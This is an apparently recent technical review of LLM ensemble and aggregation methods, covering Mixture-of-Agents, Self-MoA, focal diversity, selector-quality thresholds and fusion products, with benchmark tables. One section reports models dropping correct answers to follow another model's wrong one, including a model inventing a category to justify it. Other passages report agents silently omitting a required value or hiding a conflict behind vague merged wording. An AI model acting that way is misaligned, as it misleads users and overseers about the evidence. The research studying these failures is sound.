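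In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote an instruction that later experiments have reused. They told the aggregator to turn the responses into a single high-quality reply, warned it that some of the information "may be biased or incorrect", and told it not to simply copy a response. Parulekar and colleagues adapted this instruction as a baseline for their own method. They showed the aggregator each candidate's reasoning as well as its answer, and told it that it could agree with one response or use the reasoning to reach a better answer.

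Neither version explains what to do when two candidates contradict each other. The instruction in *MAVEN* (2026), a system in which several models draft the same text, is more specific:

1. Find the core information on which all the drafts agree.
2. Find the points on which they differ or contradict each other.
3. Find useful information that appears in only one draft.
4. Write a new draft that keeps the agreed information and the useful extras. Where the drafts contradict each other, either state the contradiction or choose the side with stronger evidence.

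The aggregator still has to judge which side has the stronger evidence. If two drafts give different dates for an event and the aggregator has no source to consult, the instruction doesn't help it choose.

### How the synthesis can be right when every candidate is wrong

Candidates can fail at different steps, and an aggregator can combine the correct steps from each. Suppose a problem has five steps, and each of three candidates gets each step right 80% of the time, independently. A single candidate gets all five right 33% of the time. At least one of the three does so 70% of the time, so a perfect selector would be right on 70% of problems. An aggregator that could always recognise the correct version of a step would be right on 96%, because it only needs each step to be right in at least one candidate. One that followed the majority at each step would be right on 58%.

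Real solutions offer less to combine, because an early mistake usually changes the numbers in every later step and candidates often make the same mistake. *CoT-based Synthesizer*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, presents a method designed to reach a right answer even when all the candidates are flawed. Its aggregator reasons step by step about how the candidates complement each other.

The aggregator may also ignore the candidates and solve the problem itself. A strong model that corrects the answers of three weak models might have given the same final answer without reading theirs.

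### From LLM-Blender to LLM-TOPLA

*LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) combines answers from several models because the open models of the time had different strengths. When eleven of them answered 5,000 instructions, the most successful, Vicuna, gave the best answer to only 21%. To rank the answers, LLM-Blender uses a small trained model called PairRanker, which takes the instruction and two candidates and predicts which candidate is better. It compares all 55 pairs of the eleven candidates, each in both orders. Another trained model, GenFuser, then writes the final answer from the instruction and the three highest-ranked candidates.

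Jiang and colleagues had ChatGPT compare the results. LLM-Blender's average rank among twelve methods was 3.2, compared with 3.9 for the best single model. Its answer was among the top three on 69% of the instructions, compared with 53% for Vicuna's. The choice of judge probably helped LLM-Blender. In the dataset, 93% of the examples came from GPT-4 or ChatGPT, so GenFuser had learned to write like the model that judged it.

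Mixture-of-Agents combines answers from several models and needs no training. The models, called proposers, first answer the question separately. In the next layer, each model reads all of these answers and writes a new one, and further layers can repeat the process. In the last layer, a single model, called the aggregator, writes the output. The main version has six open-weight models and three layers, so one question takes 13 model runs (6 + 6 + 1).

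Wang and colleagues tested Mixture-of-Agents mainly on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions on which a GPT-4-based evaluator compares each response with one from GPT-4. After a correction for length, Mixture-of-Agents won 65.1% of the comparisons and GPT-4o won 57.5%. Qwen1.5-110B, which served as the final aggregator, won only 43.9% by itself. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades responses out of 10, the gain was much smaller. Mixture-of-Agents scored 9.25, GPT-4o 9.19 and GPT-4 Turbo 9.31. Both tests measure which answers GPT-4 prefers, so they are weak evidence that synthesis makes answers more accurate.

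The aggregator seems to do more than select the best proposal. When Wang and colleagues had it select one of the proposals instead of writing a new answer, the score was much lower. The answers it wrote also tended to overlap more with the proposals that the evaluator rated highest.

More proposals helped too, although most of the benefit came from adding just one. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval for a version with two layers:

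| Number of proposals | From different models | From one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| 2 | 58.8% | 54.5% |
| 3 | 58.0% | 56.1% |
| 6 | 61.3% | 56.7% |

Wang and colleagues take this as evidence for mixing models, but the single model in the right-hand column appears to be Qwen1.5-110B, which was not the best proposer. When WizardLM 8x22B supplied the proposals, the same aggregator won 63.8%, more than with the mixed group. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* later argued for Self-MoA, which takes all its candidates from the best single model. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, 2026) argues that the value of mixing depends on the aggregator's quality.

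A model that writes useful proposals may be bad at combining them. WizardLM had a win rate of only 52.9% as the aggregator, lower than when it wrote proposals. The gap was wider for Llama 3 70B. Its proposals led to a win rate of 60.6%, but its win rate as the aggregator was 45.0%.

Mixture-of-Agents is still in use. *Attention-MoA* (2026) extends it by letting the models attend to the meaning of each other's responses and by stopping early when further layers are unnecessary. According to Nous Research's *Mixture of Agents* documentation, users of the Hermes agent can choose a preset group of models from the same menu as single models.

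Tekin, Ilhan and colleagues, in *LLM-TOPLA* (2024), returned to training and added a step for choosing the models. Eight models can form 247 groups of two or more, and running all eight is expensive. LLM-TOPLA ranks the groups by focal diversity, the measure that Kim later audited. For each model i in a group of S, it takes the questions that model i got wrong. If pⱼ is the share of these on which exactly j models in the group were wrong, then

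P₁ = Σⱼ (j/S) pⱼ,

P₂ = Σⱼ [j(j − 1)/(S(S − 1))] pⱼ,

dᵢ = 1 − P₂/P₁.

P₁ is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the group is wrong on one of these questions, and P₂ is the probability that two randomly chosen members are both wrong. Focal diversity is the average of dᵢ over the group. For example, suppose one of three models gets ten questions wrong. It alone is wrong on six, one other model is also wrong on three, and all three are wrong on the last. P₁ is 0.5, P₂ is 0.2 and dᵢ is 0.6. dᵢ would be 1 if the model always failed alone and 0 if all three always failed together.

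Tekin and colleagues found that groups with higher focal diversity tended to score higher, and that some groups of two to four models beat the full set of eight. These correlations did not control for the members' accuracy. When Kim controlled for it in majority votes, the link between focal diversity and the gain from voting almost disappeared. LLM-TOPLA uses trained aggregators instead of voting, so the measure might still be useful there.

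For multiple-choice questions, a small neural network takes the probability that each model gives to each option and learns which patterns of disagreement point to which answer. For mathematics, it uses how often each answer appears in repeated runs. In both cases it selects one of the candidate answers. For open-ended text, a language model first summarises the candidates. A trained model with 149 million parameters then takes the question and the summaries and writes a new answer. To reduce computation, it compares each word of the summaries only with nearby words and the words of the question, which it compares with the whole input.

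LLM-TOPLA scored 2.2 percentage points above Mixtral on MMLU and 2.1 points above the best rival ensemble on GSM8K. On XSum, a news summarisation dataset, it beat the strongest rivals by more than 38 points on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference. Much of that gain probably comes from learning the style of the reference summaries, which would raise the score even if the candidates never disagreed.

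### Reading the reasoning behind a unanimous answer

Most methods that analyse differences do nothing when the final answers agree, even though the reasoning behind those answers can differ. Suppose three runs all give 160 dollars for the shoe-shop order, but one includes the 10% discount at the start and never applies it. A vote returns 160, while an aggregator that reads all three solutions can find the discount, apply it and return 144.

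Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, argue that an ensemble should combine the candidates' reasoning traces (the full text of their reasoning) instead of their answers. In their experiments, an aggregator that read the traces sometimes recovered the right solution after all the candidates had agreed on a wrong one. It did this by combining correct intermediate steps, including steps from minority solutions that a vote would have discarded. Helpful corrections consistently outweighed harmful ones.

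That balance is hard to achieve because unanimous answers are usually right. Suppose the candidates agree on 800 of 1,000 questions and are right on 760 of them. An aggregator that corrects a quarter of the 40 errors gains ten right answers, but spoiling 1.3% of the 760 that were already right cancels that gain. For comparison, AgentAuditor's judge spoiled 2.7% of the correct majorities on GSM8K.

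Fadnavis and colleagues built a method called Self-Consistent Mixture of Agents around this result:

- It rewords the question in several ways that keep the meaning, and one model answers each version.
- An aggregator reads all the traces, even when the answers agree.
- The aggregator starts from the majority answer and refines it, instead of writing a new answer from nothing.

Fadnavis and colleagues prove that with this safeguard, which they call anchored refinement, the result doesn't get worse. Such a proof has to depend on assumptions about the aggregator, because without a verifier, any method that sometimes overrules the majority can overrule a correct majority on a particular question.

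Rewording the question did not raise the limit on majority voting, because the error correlations stayed the same. Nogueira and colleagues similarly found that varying the prompt made almost no difference to votes among programs. But the reworded questions produced different reasoning, which gave the aggregator more correct steps to choose from. The pool of candidates can therefore contain more useful information even when the final answers are no more diverse.

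One model with reworded questions did better than pools of different models on logic and other structured reasoning, graduate-level science, competition mathematics and competitive programming. The method's scores were:

| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 296 | 86.5% |
| GPQA | 198 | 73.2% |
| AIME | 90 | 91.1% |
| LCB-Hard (hard programming problems) | 171 | 62.6% |

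These sets are small, and on AIME one question is worth 1.1 points. The result also doesn't rule out a benefit from combining different models. If the single model is the strongest available, its pool contains only that model's traces, whereas a mixed pool includes traces from weaker models. Rewording may not be the best way to vary one model's reasoning. It did slightly worse than plain sampling in He and colleagues' tests, although their system compared programs by their behaviour and did not read any reasoning.

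### How much the candidates contribute

Comparing an ensemble with a vote or with its average member doesn't show whether the aggregator needed the candidates. Kim (2026) tested this in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, using 200 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires finding and combining facts. The same aggregator answered every question under four conditions: with no candidates, one candidate, one candidate repeated three times, and three candidates generated separately. It saw only the candidates' final answers.

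Kim ran the experiment with two groups of candidates. The weaker group came from Solar Mini4, Qwen3.8-Flash and Haiku 4.5, with tight output limits. The stronger group came from Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Sonnet 5.5, which were allowed to reason at much greater length.

| What the aggregator saw | Weaker candidates | Stronger candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No candidates | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| One candidate | 45.2% | 55.3% |
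| One candidate, repeated three times | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| Three separate candidates | 41.5% | 62.0% |

Three weaker candidates lowered the aggregator's accuracy by 5 points, while three stronger ones raised it by 15.5. By Kim's counts, the weaker candidates were right 21% of the time, less than half as often as the aggregator alone, and the stronger ones about 55% of the time. Wang and colleagues had found that models write better responses when given weaker ones, but their evaluation used open-ended text, where even a poor response may contain a point worth adding, while a wrong short answer contains little that an aggregator can use.

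Even the 62.0% may not justify an ensemble, because Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 61.5% on FRAMES by itself in an earlier test with somewhat different settings. The aggregator may have gained mostly by copying a better model's answer, in which case a user could run that model alone.

The four conditions also show why estimates of the value of diversity can conflict. Kim splits the total gain into two parts:

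several − none = (several − baseline) + (baseline − none).

The benefit credited to having different candidates depends on whether the baseline is one candidate repeated or one candidate shown once, although the total is the same either way. With the weaker group, three separate candidates scored 2.7 points more than one repeated candidate but 3.7 points less than one shown once, so diversity appears to help in the first comparison and hurt in the second. With the stronger group, the estimated benefit is 3.3 points over the repeated candidate and 6.7 over the single one.

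An aggregator that writes its own answer can still behave partly like a vote, because it seems to treat repeated copies of an answer as extra support. With the weaker group, showing a wrong answer three times instead of once lowered accuracy by 8.7 points. With the stronger group, repeating a right answer raised accuracy by 5.8 points. In a separate experiment on 197 cases with conflicting answers, varying how many times each answer appeared changed accuracy by 8.1 points.

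The choice of baseline matters even more in Kim's results for pairs of models on MultiHopRAG, whose questions require facts from several news articles. The aggregator scored 9.3 points higher with two different candidates than with one candidate repeated, but only 1.0 point higher than with one candidate shown once, and 3.0 points lower than with no candidates. Only the 9.3-point difference was statistically clear. There was no sign that even one candidate helped the aggregator, although the 9.3-point difference alone would suggest adding a second model.

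An automatic grader marked the answers and was often too strict. In a sample of 60 responses from Kim's wider set of experiments, it rejected 10 of the 26 that people judged correct, mostly because of differences in wording. The true scores are probably higher than those in the table, and the gaps between conditions could also change if the grader was stricter in some than in others.

Kim also tried showing the aggregator the candidates' written explanations. This did not clearly increase the benefit of having different candidates on either benchmark, which seems to conflict with Fadnavis and colleagues' case for reading traces. The tasks may explain the difference, because a proof or a program has many intermediate steps that an aggregator can check and reuse, while the explanation of a factual answer may only repeat the answer's factual error. The explanations Kim used also left out the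 models' hidden reasoning.

### When a wrong candidate persuades the aggregator

Reading another model's wrong answer can make a model abandon its own correct one. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) describes a question about which director, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, is from the United States. According to the evidence, Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut. DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly chose Richter when it worked alone. After reading a message from another model that had chosen Wang, it called this choice odd in its reasoning but followed it "for consistency".

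The model had the evidence it needed and identified the problem, so more information would not have helped. In another case from the same study, Kimi K2.6 listed the correct answer, Macaronesia, in its reasoning, then justified the other model's wrong answer with an invented category that did not appear in the evidence.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that when all the other models chose the same wrong option, models that had been right often switched to it. Models that had already been wrong often switched to it too, so their errors became more alike. Asking a model to reason step by step did not reliably help, because the model sometimes defended an early wrong answer even when all the others were right. Models asked to reflect before revising often returned to their original answers, which undid good changes as well as bad ones.

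These experiments tested models that revise their own answers, while an aggregator may not start with one. But they show why telling an aggregator to evaluate the candidates critically may not be enough. The aggregator could write its own answer first and then compare it with the candidates, but the reflection results suggest that it might keep that answer when it should change it.

### What disappears in the merged answer

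Candidate answers can leave out information that the aggregator needs. In another of Kim's experiments, each of three candidates came from a different packet of source documents, and the aggregator received only their final answers. It answered 47.2% of the FRAMES questions correctly. It answered 65.6% correctly when given the documents without the candidates, and 65.7% when given both, so the candidates added almost nothing once it could read the documents.

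On MultiHopRAG, the aggregator scored 91.0% with the documents alone, 74.7% with the candidates alone and 80.7% with both. Adding the candidates lowered its score by about 10 points even though it already had all the evidence. Giving the documents directly to one model is therefore an important alternative to test when they fit in one prompt.

The aggregator can also drop information it received. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) describes three agents that prepare a configuration file for running software on a group of servers. The configuration manager specifies a verified container image, the package of software that the servers should run. The security auditor, working from different information, specifies another image. The deployment engineer merges their messages into a complete, valid file that omits the verified image. A test that checks only whether the file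 works would not detect the mistake.

Unlike a wrong total, the file doesn't show that there was a conflict. The deployment engineer had to choose between two images that seemed equally authoritative, and the messages didn't identify either as a fixed requirement. Combining parts of both messages works well for separate steps of a calculation, but not when the file can hold only one image.

To measure such losses, Mazumder and colleagues placed a unique string, such as the name of a data source, at a known point in a network of agents and recorded how far it travelled. On average, it got 94% of the way with Qwen3.5-35B, 80% with GPT-4.1 mini and 63% with Llama 3.1 8B. The arrangement of the agents explained 7% to 40% of the variation. Losses were substantially higher where several branches met at one agent than in a simple chain, because an agent weighing competing inputs may discard a requirement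 that only one of them contains.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled because Mazumder and colleagues designed each task for a particular arrangement. The comparisons match tasks by subject and difficulty, but the tasks still differ as well as the connections. The measure also counts a string as lost if an agent paraphrases it. That is reasonable for the name of a container image, which must be exact, but would overstate the loss of a requirement that can be reworded.

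Synthesis can also hide a conflict behind vague wording. If one report recommends releasing a product and another recommends waiting for a safety test, a merged report might recommend "a careful release", which neither report supports. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) calls this a fabricated consensus and proposes reporting the conflict when the merged answer lacks support.

A program can easily prevent some losses by collecting exact requirements, such as image names, dates and spending limits, before the merge and searching for them in the result. It can return any missing item to the aggregator with the name of the agent that supplied it. In the container example, this check would flag the verified image as missing, but someone would still have to decide which of the two images the servers should run. Requirements in ordinary language are harder to protect because a program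 can't find them by matching text, and a model that checks for them may overlook the same ones the aggregator did.

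## Choosing or blending, mixed models or one model repeated

An ensemble can mix different models or repeat the best one, and it can select one candidate answer or blend several. Experiments have given opposite results on both choices.

### Repeating the best model

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* changes only the source of the candidates in the Mixture-of-Agents design. Its method, Self-MoA, samples six answers to each question from WizardLM 8x22B, the strongest of the six models, at a temperature of 0.7. Qwen1.5-110B then writes the final answer.

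| Arrangement | Model runs | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM alone | 1 | 53.1% | 8.99 |
| Six models, two layers | 7 | 59.1% | 9.06 |
| Six models, three layers | 13 | 65.4% | 9.25 |
| WizardLM six times, two layers | 7 | 65.7% | 9.13 |

With seven runs per question, repeating WizardLM scored 6.6 percentage points higher on AlpacaEval than mixing the six models, and about the same as mixing them with 13 runs. On MT-Bench, its lead at seven runs was only 0.07 points, and the 13-run mix scored higher.

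The paper also compared blending with a form of selection in which the aggregator picks the answer most consistent with the others. On AlpacaEval, this selection method scored 53.8% with six different models and 60.2% with six runs of WizardLM, more than 5 points below blending in both cases. Selecting for quality rather than consistency might have closed the gap.

To test accuracy as well as GPT-4's preferences, the researchers used three small models with different strengths: Qwen2-7B for exam questions (MMLU), DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite for predicting the inputs and outputs of short Python functions (CRUX), and Qwen2-Math-7B for competition problems (MATH). They tried 13 ways of mixing six candidates from these models.

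| | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one answer | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best of the 13 mixes | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Best model repeated, Qwen2-7B as aggregator | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |
| Best model repeated and also used as aggregator | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% |

Self-MoA beat every mix on all three benchmarks. On CRUX and MATH, even the best mix did worse than a single answer from the specialist. But on MATH, Self-MoA scored only 0.2 points higher than a single answer and used several times the computation.

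A user has to know what kind of question is coming to choose the right specialist to repeat. The researchers also treated the three benchmarks as one task, so a single model had to answer every question. In that test, DeepSeek-Coder repeated six times averaged 59.7%, and two of the 13 mixes beat it, by 0.2 and 0.4 points. Leads that small could easily be chance with 13 mixes to choose from.

### How much diversity makes up for lower accuracy

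To separate the effects of accuracy and diversity, the researchers built about 70 sets of candidates per benchmark by varying the models and the temperature. They then fitted the equation

t = αq + βd + γ,

where t is the ensemble's accuracy, q is the average accuracy of the candidates and d is their diversity. They measured diversity by the Vendi Score, which estimates how many effectively different answers a set contains. Six identical answers score 1, six answers with nothing in common score 6, and two groups of three identical answers score 2 if the groups have nothing in common. Both q and d are in standard deviations, so α and β are the changes in percentage points when each rises by one standard deviation.

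| Benchmark | Accuracy (α) | Diversity (β) | Diversity needed to offset one unit of lost accuracy (α/β) | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 77% |
| CRUX | 4.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 69% |
| MATH | 4.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 76% |

Diversity helped on all three benchmarks when accuracy stayed the same. Mixing models usually did worse than repeating one because the added models lowered average accuracy, which hurt more than their diversity helped.

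These coefficients depend on the pool. The three models' accuracies on MATH ranged from 54% to 70%, so the choice of model made a large difference. Mixing equally accurate models would not sacrifice accuracy, which fits Chen's finding that mixing helps when models have similar accuracy.

In one of the paper's two closer comparisons, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2-7B scored 66.4% and 66.2% on MMLU by themselves. With Qwen as the aggregator, combining six Llama answers scored 71.3%, three from each model 70.7%, and six Qwen answers 69.0%. The individual scores were almost no help in predicting that Llama was the better model to repeat, and mixing the models avoided most of the loss from repeating Qwen instead.

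The other test used a sequential version of Self-MoA, in which the aggregator reads a few answers at a time and carries its latest draft forward. After the aggregator had combined 30 Qwen answers, adding answers from Llama raised accuracy by about 2 points. Adding answers from DeepSeek-Coder, which scores about 5 points lower than Qwen on MMLU, reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points.

Finding the best model to repeat may be harder with stronger models. In three pools of larger or more capable models, *Compositional RL* (2026) found no significant correlation between models' individual benchmark scores and how well they worked in combination. This held for all three types of method it tested.

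### How good the selector has to be

Maryanskyy and two co-authors argue that the results conflict because a mixed group helps only if the aggregator is good enough at finding the group's best candidate.

Let M be the average quality of the candidates and O the average quality of the best candidate for each question, which a perfect selector would return. If a real selector returns candidates of average quality Q, its selector quality is

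s = (Q − M)/(O − M).

A random choice has s = 0 and a perfect selector has s = 1. Rearranging gives Q = M + s(O − M). The mixed group therefore beats the best model, whose quality is μ_best, when

M + s(O − M) > μ_best,

which means that s must exceed

s* = (μ_best − M)/(O − M).

Suppose the best model has a quality of 0.80, the candidates average 0.70, and a perfect selector would reach 0.90. Then s* = (0.80 − 0.70)/(0.90 − 0.70) = 0.5. A selector with s = 0.6 returns answers of average quality 0.82, so the group is worth using. With s = 0.4 the average is 0.78, so the best model alone would do better.

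Adding a weak model usually lowers M, but it can raise O by answering questions that the others miss. If M falls to 0.60 and O rises to 0.92, s* rises to 0.20/0.32 = 0.63. The group has a higher ceiling but needs a better selector to benefit.

DEI had an s of about 0.33 with ten different agents. The trained tournament in CHASE-SQL had an s of about 0.5, compared with 0.3 for a majority vote over the same queries.

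### The experiment on 42 tasks

Maryanskyy and his co-authors tested the idea on 42 tasks, including debugging, logic puzzles, poetry and policy questions. They compared each ensemble's output with a single answer from Claude Opus, so a win rate of 0.5 means the ensemble did no better than Opus alone.

Each ensemble had three candidate answers. In three of the arrangements, a panel of Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3 compared the candidates in pairs and selected one. In the vote, the models that had written the candidates each picked the one they judged best. In the synthesis, Sonnet read all three and wrote a new answer.

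| Candidates | Aggregator | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Panel selects | 0.929 | 0.726 | 1.0 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Panel selects | 0.810 | 0.611 | 2.5 |
| Opus three times | Panel selects | 0.512 | 0.500 | 2.0 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Members vote | 0.496 | 0.506 | 1.9 |
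| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sonnet synthesises | 0.179 | 0.312 | 1.9 |

The original win rates are biased towards the panel, because the same three judges selected the answers and then graded them. The "independent" column shows grades from two judges that took no part in the selection. In their grades, the lead of the panel with Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini over the last three arrangements in the table was 53–67% smaller, but the ranking barely changed.

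The remaining lead doesn't prove that diversity helped. All comparisons are with Opus, so if GPT-5.4 or Gemini was better at these tasks, the three-model team could have won by choosing that model's answers. DeepSeek, the only original judge whose developer made none of the candidate models, gave the three-model team a win rate of 0.595 and the repeated Opus team 0.619. The win rates also measure the judges' preferences, even on mathematics tasks with right answers.

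Sonnet, a cheaper model than Opus, wrote the synthesised answers that competed with Opus's, which put the synthesis at a disadvantage and may explain some of its poor result. The high score of the team with Haiku is exploratory, and replacing GPT-5.4 with Haiku changed both the team's strength and its mix of developers. The published costs leave out the single Opus answer, so readers cannot tell from them whether any ensemble was worth the extra money.

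### Repeated samples also offer a choice

The formula for s* assumes that repeated runs of one model give a selector nothing to choose from, so that O and M are equal. In support, Maryanskyy and his co-authors report that the independent judges declared a tie in all 756 comparisons involving the repeated Opus team. But one judge declared a tie in 99.6% of all its comparisons, so some of these ties may show only that the judges couldn't tell which answer was better.

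The assumption is clearly wrong for many tasks with checkable answers. DEI chose among ten runs of one software agent, Moatless, and resolved about 10 percentage points more issues than the average run. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates, across 21 models and 16 benchmarks, that perfect selection among models would eliminate 54% of errors compared with the top model on each benchmark at the same cost. If the selector could also choose among repeated runs, this would rise to 82%.

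Allowing for this raises the threshold. Let M₁ and O₁ be the average and the perfect selector's score for one model repeated, and M₂ and O₂ the same for the mixed group. If the selector has the same s for both, the mixed group wins when

s > (M₁ − M₂)/[(O₂ − M₂) − (O₁ − M₁)],

provided that the mixed group offers more to gain from selection. In the earlier example, suppose that a perfect selector could raise the best model from 0.80 to 0.88 by choosing among its repeated runs. The threshold becomes 0.10/(0.20 − 0.08) = 0.83 instead of 0.5. If it could raise the best model to 0.90, no selector would make the mixed group better.

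The proposed explanation also fails for blending. Maryanskyy and his co-authors assume that synthesis has an s of about zero, which would make its result no better than the average candidate. The six models in Mixture-of-Agents average 37% on AlpacaEval alone, yet the two-layer version scored 59.1%, above its best member's 53.1%. Maryanskyy's team suggests that Mixture-of-Agents did well because it refines its answers over several rounds, but the two-layer version blends only once. The threshold is still useful for deciding whether to select from a mixed group.

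### Adjusting the mix to the task

In *Balancing Act*, Abdulaal, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested blending on several types of task and found that the best amount of diversity varied between them. They started with the same six models as Mixture-of-Agents, and in each layer a program discarded the two answers whose meaning differed most from the rest. It found these by turning the answers into vectors and measuring how much removing each one reduced the overall spread.

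| Benchmark | All six answers | Two most unusual removed |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.9% | 94.2% |
| MATH | 55.2% | 56.4% |
| CSQA (commonsense questions) | 84.3% | 85.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 59.5% | 58.7% |
| MT-Bench | 9.19 | 8.97 |

Removing unusual answers helped slightly with mathematics and commonsense questions but hurt slightly with open-ended instructions. Removing the two most typical answers lowered scores on six of seven benchmarks, by up to 6%, and left GSM8K almost unchanged.

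In another experiment, a program adjusted the group over repeated runs by replacing the least helpful model with a second copy of the most helpful one. It divided each change in the score among the models according to how much each model's use had changed. For example, if a copy of Llama replaces Mixtral and the score rises by 1 point, Llama gets a credit of +0.5 and Mixtral −0.5.

When the program optimised for GSM8K, it ended with one model repeated. GSM8K accuracy rose from 93.5% to 96.2%, while the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 59.6% to 55.9%. When it optimised for AlpacaEval, the win rate rose to 61.7% and GSM8K accuracy fell to 91.4%. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the program chose each group by its score on the same benchmark. The losses were measured on the other benchmark, so they don't have this problem.

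Abdulaal and colleagues also found that blending the candidates worked better than having a model rank them and return the best one, the opposite of the result on the 42 tasks. The two experiments used different models, tasks and selectors, so they don't show whether blending or selection is better in general.

Their final method identifies the skills a question requires and calls the models that should be good at them. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks, it scored 86.1%, compared with 83.8% for the fixed mix and 84.6% for Llama 3 70B alone. The candidates added almost nothing when the aggregator was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model, as the method scored 93.12% and Sonnet alone scored 93.11%.

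### Different readings of one question

A single model can also give different answers when a question has more than one meaning. "Is a tomato a fruit?" has one answer in botany and another in a kitchen. Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, had GPT-3.5 write three interpretations of each yes-or-no question. One model answered all three, and a vote decided the result. They compared this with a vote among three models that answered the same interpretation, so both methods used three answers per question.

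On average, the vote across interpretations scored 1.4 points below its best member with GPT models and 11.1 above with Llama models. The vote across models scored 3.7 and 10.5 points below. Rosales and Miret conclude that interpretations are the better source of diversity, but their figures for GPT-4 are less favourable:

| Dataset | GPT-4, original question | GPT-4, vote across interpretations | Vote across three GPT models |
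|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 80.4% | 77.9% | 77.3% |
| StrategyQA | 74.9% | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| PubMedQA | 68.5% | 81.8% | 92.8% |

On two of the three datasets, a single GPT-4 answer to the original question beat both votes. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, had written the interpretations and may have introduced mistakes. On the third, PubMedQA, the vote across models did best.

The large gain for the Llama models probably has little to do with interpretation. On BoolQ, Llama 2 was right only 8% to 10% of the time on the individual interpretations, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Many of its responses must therefore have lacked a recognisable yes or no, and three attempts gave it a better chance of producing an answer the program could read. The experiment didn't include a vote among three ordinary samples of the original question, so it doesn't show whether rewriting the question helped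 more than asking it again.

### Equal budgets and recent models

Comparisons should give each method the same budget, but *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that studies with positive results for groups of agents rarely do this. Matching the number of calls only roughly equalises budgets, because models differ in price and in how much they write.

In *From Small to Large* (2026), a majority vote of twelve models scored 88.0% on medical questions, while the best single model scored 88.3%. The vote cost 10.2 times as much. The best of the 495 possible groups of four scored 89.4% at 3.1 times the single model's price. That 1.1-point gain is optimistic, since the researchers picked the group after seeing the results.

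*Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making* (2026) compares methods that use the same number of calls to analyse reviews. With three calls each, Qwen 3.6 35B alone scored 88.9%, while an average of several models scored 57.7%. The group needed less computation, an estimated 0.13 seconds per review against 0.21, but using the saved time for more calls would have added little accuracy. Increasing another group from five calls to fifty raised its score only from 60.5% to 60.8%. Averaging did make the results more stable, since the groups chose the same winner every time, while individual models sometimes changed theirs.

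Other results favour mixing. *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) ran its multi-round voting procedure with a mixed group and again with the best member alone, and attributes the improvement to the mix rather than the extra computation. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) studied forecasting with five runs per question, divided among five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. No model could have more than three runs, which leaves 101 possible divisions. Because the best forecaster could not have all five runs, the study cannot test the main claim behind Self-MoA.

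The largest experiment with equal computing budgets tested groups of agents that use tools and work over many steps. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with four kinds of group in 260 configurations of models and tasks. The single agent's success rate was the most reliable predictor of whether a group would help. An earlier version, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), found that adding agents tended to lower performance when the single agent's success rate was above about 45%.

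Under a fixed token budget, each agent in a group gets fewer tokens than a single agent would, and uses some of them for messages to the others. A group with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. But on a planning task in which each step depended on the previous ones, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

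Kim, Gu and colleagues report that their threshold correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94% of validation configurations on two software benchmarks. They call it a practical rule, not a universal law. The threshold shouldn't be applied directly to ensembles that answer single questions. On GSM8K, for example, such ensembles have improved accuracy that was already high.

Like a cascade, *RE-PRESENT* (2026) makes extra model calls only when the models disagree. It asks disputed multiple-choice questions again with the candidate answers presented differently, then combines the new responses. Across seven benchmarks and two groups of models, it improved on strong methods that ask only once, while trained selectors using the first-round responses added little.

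### Products that fuse answers

Several companies now sell access to ensembles. According to CIOL, Perplexity's Model Council sends a user's question to three models at once. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* is a model trained to call other models, including copies of itself. In OpenRouter's Fusion, a judge lists the agreements, contradictions and gaps in several answers, and then another model call writes the final answer.

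In *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, Thomas reports OpenRouter's own test on 100 research tasks. The test included fusing a model with itself, a comparison that many studies leave out. Opus 4.8 wrote the final answer in each fusion.

| Candidates | Score |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 alone, no fusion | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone, no fusion | 60.0% |
| Opus 4.8 twice | 65.5% |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 67.6% |
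| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% |

Fusing Opus with itself gained 6.7 points, and replacing one copy with GPT-5.5 added only 2.1 more. Most of the benefit therefore came from a second attempt and the synthesis. The last group cost half as much as Claude Fable 5 alone and came within a point of its 65.3% score.

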